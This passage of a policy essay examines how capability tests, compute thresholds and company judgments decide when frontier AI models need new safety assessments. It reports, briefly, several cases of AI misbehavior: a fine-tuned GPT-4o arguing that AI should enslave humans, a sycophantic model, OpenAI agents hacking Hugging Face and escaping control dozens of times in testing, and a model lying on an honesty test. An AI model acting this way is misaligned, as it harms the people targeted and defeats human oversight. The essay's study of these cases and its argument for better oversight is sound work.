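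Critics of the indices often make the opposite complaint, that high scores exaggerate what models can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from index scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

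These are good reasons to doubt forecasts based on benchmarks, but they give less assurance that a model is safe. Office work is full of vague instructions and missing context, whereas an attacker can choose a well-defined target and keep trying until something works. If the indices exaggerate, a trigger based on them will mostly produce unnecessary assessments, which waste money but do not let a dangerous model through.

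### When behavior changes and ability does not

No capability test would have stopped the flattering GPT-4o, and an experiment on the same model shows that behavior can change a lot without new skills. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

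In a second version of the experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Both models were trained to write the same code, so a coding test would have had little chance of telling them apart.

Behavior therefore needs its own screening tests, with many runs if the behavior is rare. If a model never misbehaves in 200 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean about 15,000 incidents a day in a model used a million times a day.

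### Acting on uncertain measurements

Defenders of capability triggers can accept most of this. They would reply that a trigger only has to select the right models for closer examination, which does not require measuring a jump exactly. They have three main ways to make up for poor measurements.

One is a safety margin. If a test may be wrong by 5 points, and a model may gain 8 points before the next test, the limit should be at least 13 points below the level considered dangerous. But it is hard to know how much a model may gain. Anthropic's first policy required such a buffer, but in 2024 the company admitted that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly. Such an estimate would miss a seven-month jump in hacking, so margins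 need to be widest for the skills that reinforcement learning improves fastest.

Another option is to run several tests at once, so that one may catch a jump that another misses. But this creates more false alarms. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model would set off at least one about 40% of the time. (The EU's test for "similarly safe or safer" models would be even stricter without its allowance for "a negligible margin of error", because an identical model would have only about one chance in a thousand of scoring no higher on all ten.) If the developer reruns any test that raises an alarm, using fresh questions, and counts only repeated alarms, the chance of a false alarm across the whole set falls to about 2.5%. But if each run catches a real jump 90% of the time, requiring two alarms in a row lowers that to 81%, so for the most dangerous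 skills it may be wiser to accept the false alarms.

The third is to treat uncertainty as a trigger. The rule would require a full assessment unless the developer can show that the gain is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 points. With 200 questions and independent runs, the uncertainty is so large that a measured gain of even one question would require an assessment. With paired runs, the developer could measure a gain of nearly 5 points without needing an assessment, and with 800 paired questions, about 7. Developers would therefore save money by using better tests, whereas a rule that requires proof of a gain lets those with poor tests go longer without an assessment.

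Anthropic did something similar when it could no longer confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research. It promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible response to doubt, but the work grows as tests saturate. Once a developer can no longer show that any update is below the threshold, every update needs a full assessment, and the capability trigger turns back into a rule that applies to every release.

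## Who decides that a change counts and who can check

However good the tests become, a person still has to decide whether a gain is "significant" or "material", and so far that person nearly always works for the developer. Even a compute total depends on which computing someone decides to count.

### Who makes the call

| Trigger | Who decides | Record the rules require | Who can overrule the decision |
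|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantially modified" (California) | The developer | A large developer publishes its test, and a report if the answer is yes | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| "Materially undermined" (EU Code) | The developer | A Model Report listing conditions under which its justification would fail | The AI Office, subject to the EU's courts |
| "Significantly more capable" (Anthropic's policy) | Anthropic | A published discussion, if the answer is yes | Nobody outside the company |
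| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | The developer estimates the total | A notification, if the total passes the threshold | The Commission |

In each row, a "yes" produces a document that somebody outside the company can read. A "no" usually produces much less.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic gave its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The board learns of the decision afterwards and has to approve a Risk Report only when the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether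 its judgments were right. If the officer decided in good faith that a 9-point gain was not significant, the reviewer would presumably find nothing wrong.

OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not "materially changed", if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. At the release pace of autumn 2026, the last exception could apply quite often. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", but the framework's section on model reports doesn't use that phrase. The nearest thing to an explanation is a statement that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example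 when it releases an updated model.

Outsiders can find it hard to check a developer's decision that nothing important has changed. Gallagher describes an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on a problem, and it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises a new assessment after a "material increase in performance", so the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, asked whether Google had published one. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that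 Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

The comparison probably overstates how much the model changed, because longer thinking alone can raise a score. But a gain of more than 50 points is hard to call immaterial, and users had only the spokesperson's statement to tell them which model they were using. A dated record naming the earlier model used for comparison and the person who approved the decision would at least have given a regulator something to check later.

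### The incentive not to declare

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold. Williams and Freund explain that reaching one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. That is an insider's judgment, though he had little to gain by admitting to the pressure.

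Anthropic's solution was to reduce what a company must do after declaring that it has reached a threshold. Under the new policy, a company that reaches the threshold for automated AI research mainly has to pursue a list of safety goals and publish its progress. Nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met that threshold. This fits the theory that companies are more candid when a declaration requires less of them, but Anthropic made the statement to investors, whom it had strong legal reasons not to mislead, so the new policy may be only part of the reason. The drawback is that a threshold protects people less when a company has to do little after crossing it.

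OpenAI kept a threshold with heavier consequences. In its Preparedness Framework, it promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked, but promised a technical report once its review was complete. It was not certain that the models had reached Critical, because the definition mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the attack may not have qualified. The next month, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. The prospect of halting development gives a company a reason to delay such an announcement, but evidently doesn't always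 prevent one.

A developer can also accept an unfavorable measurement but deny that the rule applies. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not cover a model designed for coding. OpenAI made a similar claim when it said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

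The incentive is weaker when the question is whether a model is "new". In California, the developer of a new model must publish a transparency report, which is a small burden compared with a launch. But a heavier duty would strengthen the incentive. If every new model had to wait for 20 business days of outside testing, a developer that released one each month would lose about four weeks of sales each time. It would then have good reason to tell the regulator that an update was modest while telling customers that it was a breakthrough. The contradiction would be public, though, and a regulator could quote the launch announcement back to the company.

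### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The argument was about what OpenAI had to do next given the test results. Nobody claimed that it had used the small version number to avoid testing.

The disputed passage of the OpenAI Preparedness Framework concerns safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on LessWrong, had said that under this passage a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" triggers these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project read the passage the same way and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards, violating SB 53, which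 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify it. OpenAI's tests had found no long-range autonomy, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group of company leaders who oversee the framework, agreed. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on proxies.

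The evidence in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is mixed. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an outside security company. The improvement in autonomy may be too small to matter, so OpenAI may have been right. However, Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, warned that the gains it saw might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI was making.

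Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Gallagher adds that OpenAI wrote in the safety report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on a later page that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's position. If the company knew the clause was unclear, it could have amended the framework before the release, but it published its clarification together with the model that benefited from it.

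California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no public ruling on the complaint. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had already concluded in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework guaranteed no particular safety practices. If they are right, a court would have trouble finding that OpenAI had violated it.

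In September 2026, the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's newer document for legal compliance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the watchdog's allegation that OpenAI broke the law three more times by releasing the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the risk tiers described in the framework. The watchdog was most concerned about the missing assessment of loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

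OpenAI has a partial defense, because in the framework it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". But it also wrote there that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that its transparency reports document the results of its risk assessments. A report with no result for loss-of-control risks seems inconsistent with those statements.

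California eventually sued OpenAI on November 16, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The suit centers on the Hugging Face attack and relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance. In September, Pho (2026) had reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The question of who decides what an unclear safety framework means is therefore still open.

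### What outsiders can now see

#### Regulators

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August, it can also fine developers, including for refusing to hand over information or give access to a model. No such fine seems to be publicly known so far, which is unsurprising because the Office has said it prefers technical talks.

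The Commission can ask for compute records, since developers must document the computing used to train a model. It can also ask why a developer did not reassess an updated model, but it would first have to learn of the update. The Act mainly covers models that developers put on the EU market, so it may not apply to an unreleased internal model like Anthropic's Model 2.

California's experience shows how slow a demand for documents can be. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By November, the department was alleging in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company had supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog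 posts and redacted messages. The inquiry did produce some information, as the complaint also reports that OpenAI admitted to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A subpoena can in principle reach unreleased models, compute records and internal decisions, but a company that objects can delay its response well past the next few releases.

#### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside the company does not have to know in advance what to ask for. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions.

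This kind of access should let METR's staff see at least some unreleased models and read internal discussions about whether an update needs a new assessment. It may not cover detailed compute records, which AI companies guard closely even from their own employees. The comparison with bank examiners also slightly overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by Anthropic's agreement.

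In mid-November, OpenAI announced a similar program with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope, which determines whether it sees unreleased models, compute records or decisions not to re-evaluate. For example, an assessor whose scope was the monitoring of internal agents might never learn that OpenAI had decided against retesting the model behind chat-latest. Having four assessors makes it more likely that one will notice a problem, unless the problem falls outside all four scopes.

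### How a false claim could come to light

| Trigger | A misleading claim | Who could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Named release | "This update is not substantial" | Customers who can still use both versions |
| Training compute | A total that leaves out part of the training | Staff, auditors or officials with access to computing logs and bills |
| Measured capability | A weak test presented as proof of a small gain | Evaluators who can test both models without safeguards |
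| Regular report | A report that omits a risky internal model | Staff and embedded evaluators |

Claims about releases are the easiest to check, because customers can send the same questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers. If a developer publishes its weights, comparing the files reveals any change. Customers will find it harder to tell whether a change is dangerous, because the developer's filters block many of the hacking and biology questions they would need to ask.

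A false compute total would be hard for customers to detect but hard to hide from anyone with access to the developer's records. On the Commission's assumptions about H100 chips, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. A developer that used twice that much and reported only half of it would have to keep millions of chip-hours out of its logs and bills. It would be easier to describe some of the training as a failed experiment, which the Commission does not count. A small update that adds half a percent to the total could also go unnoticed, because the estimate is allowed to be wrong by 30%.

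Capability claims are the hardest to disprove because a developer can mislead people without inventing any numbers. Suppose it tests an updated model five times, each time with 200 fresh questions, and reports only the lowest score. If the model's true score is 60%, the reported score will typically be about 56%, and a gain of 6 points will look like a gain of 2. An outside evaluator who reran the test might get a higher score, but the developer could reasonably blame chance. Only someone who could see the records of all five runs would know what had happened. Weak elicitation is even harder to prove, since a developer that made little effort to draw out the model's abilities may have left no record of what the model could have done.

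When a company reports on a regular schedule, anyone can see that a report is late, but almost nobody outside the company can tell that a report omits a model. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. If the company had left it out, an employee or one of METR's six staff would have been most likely to notice.
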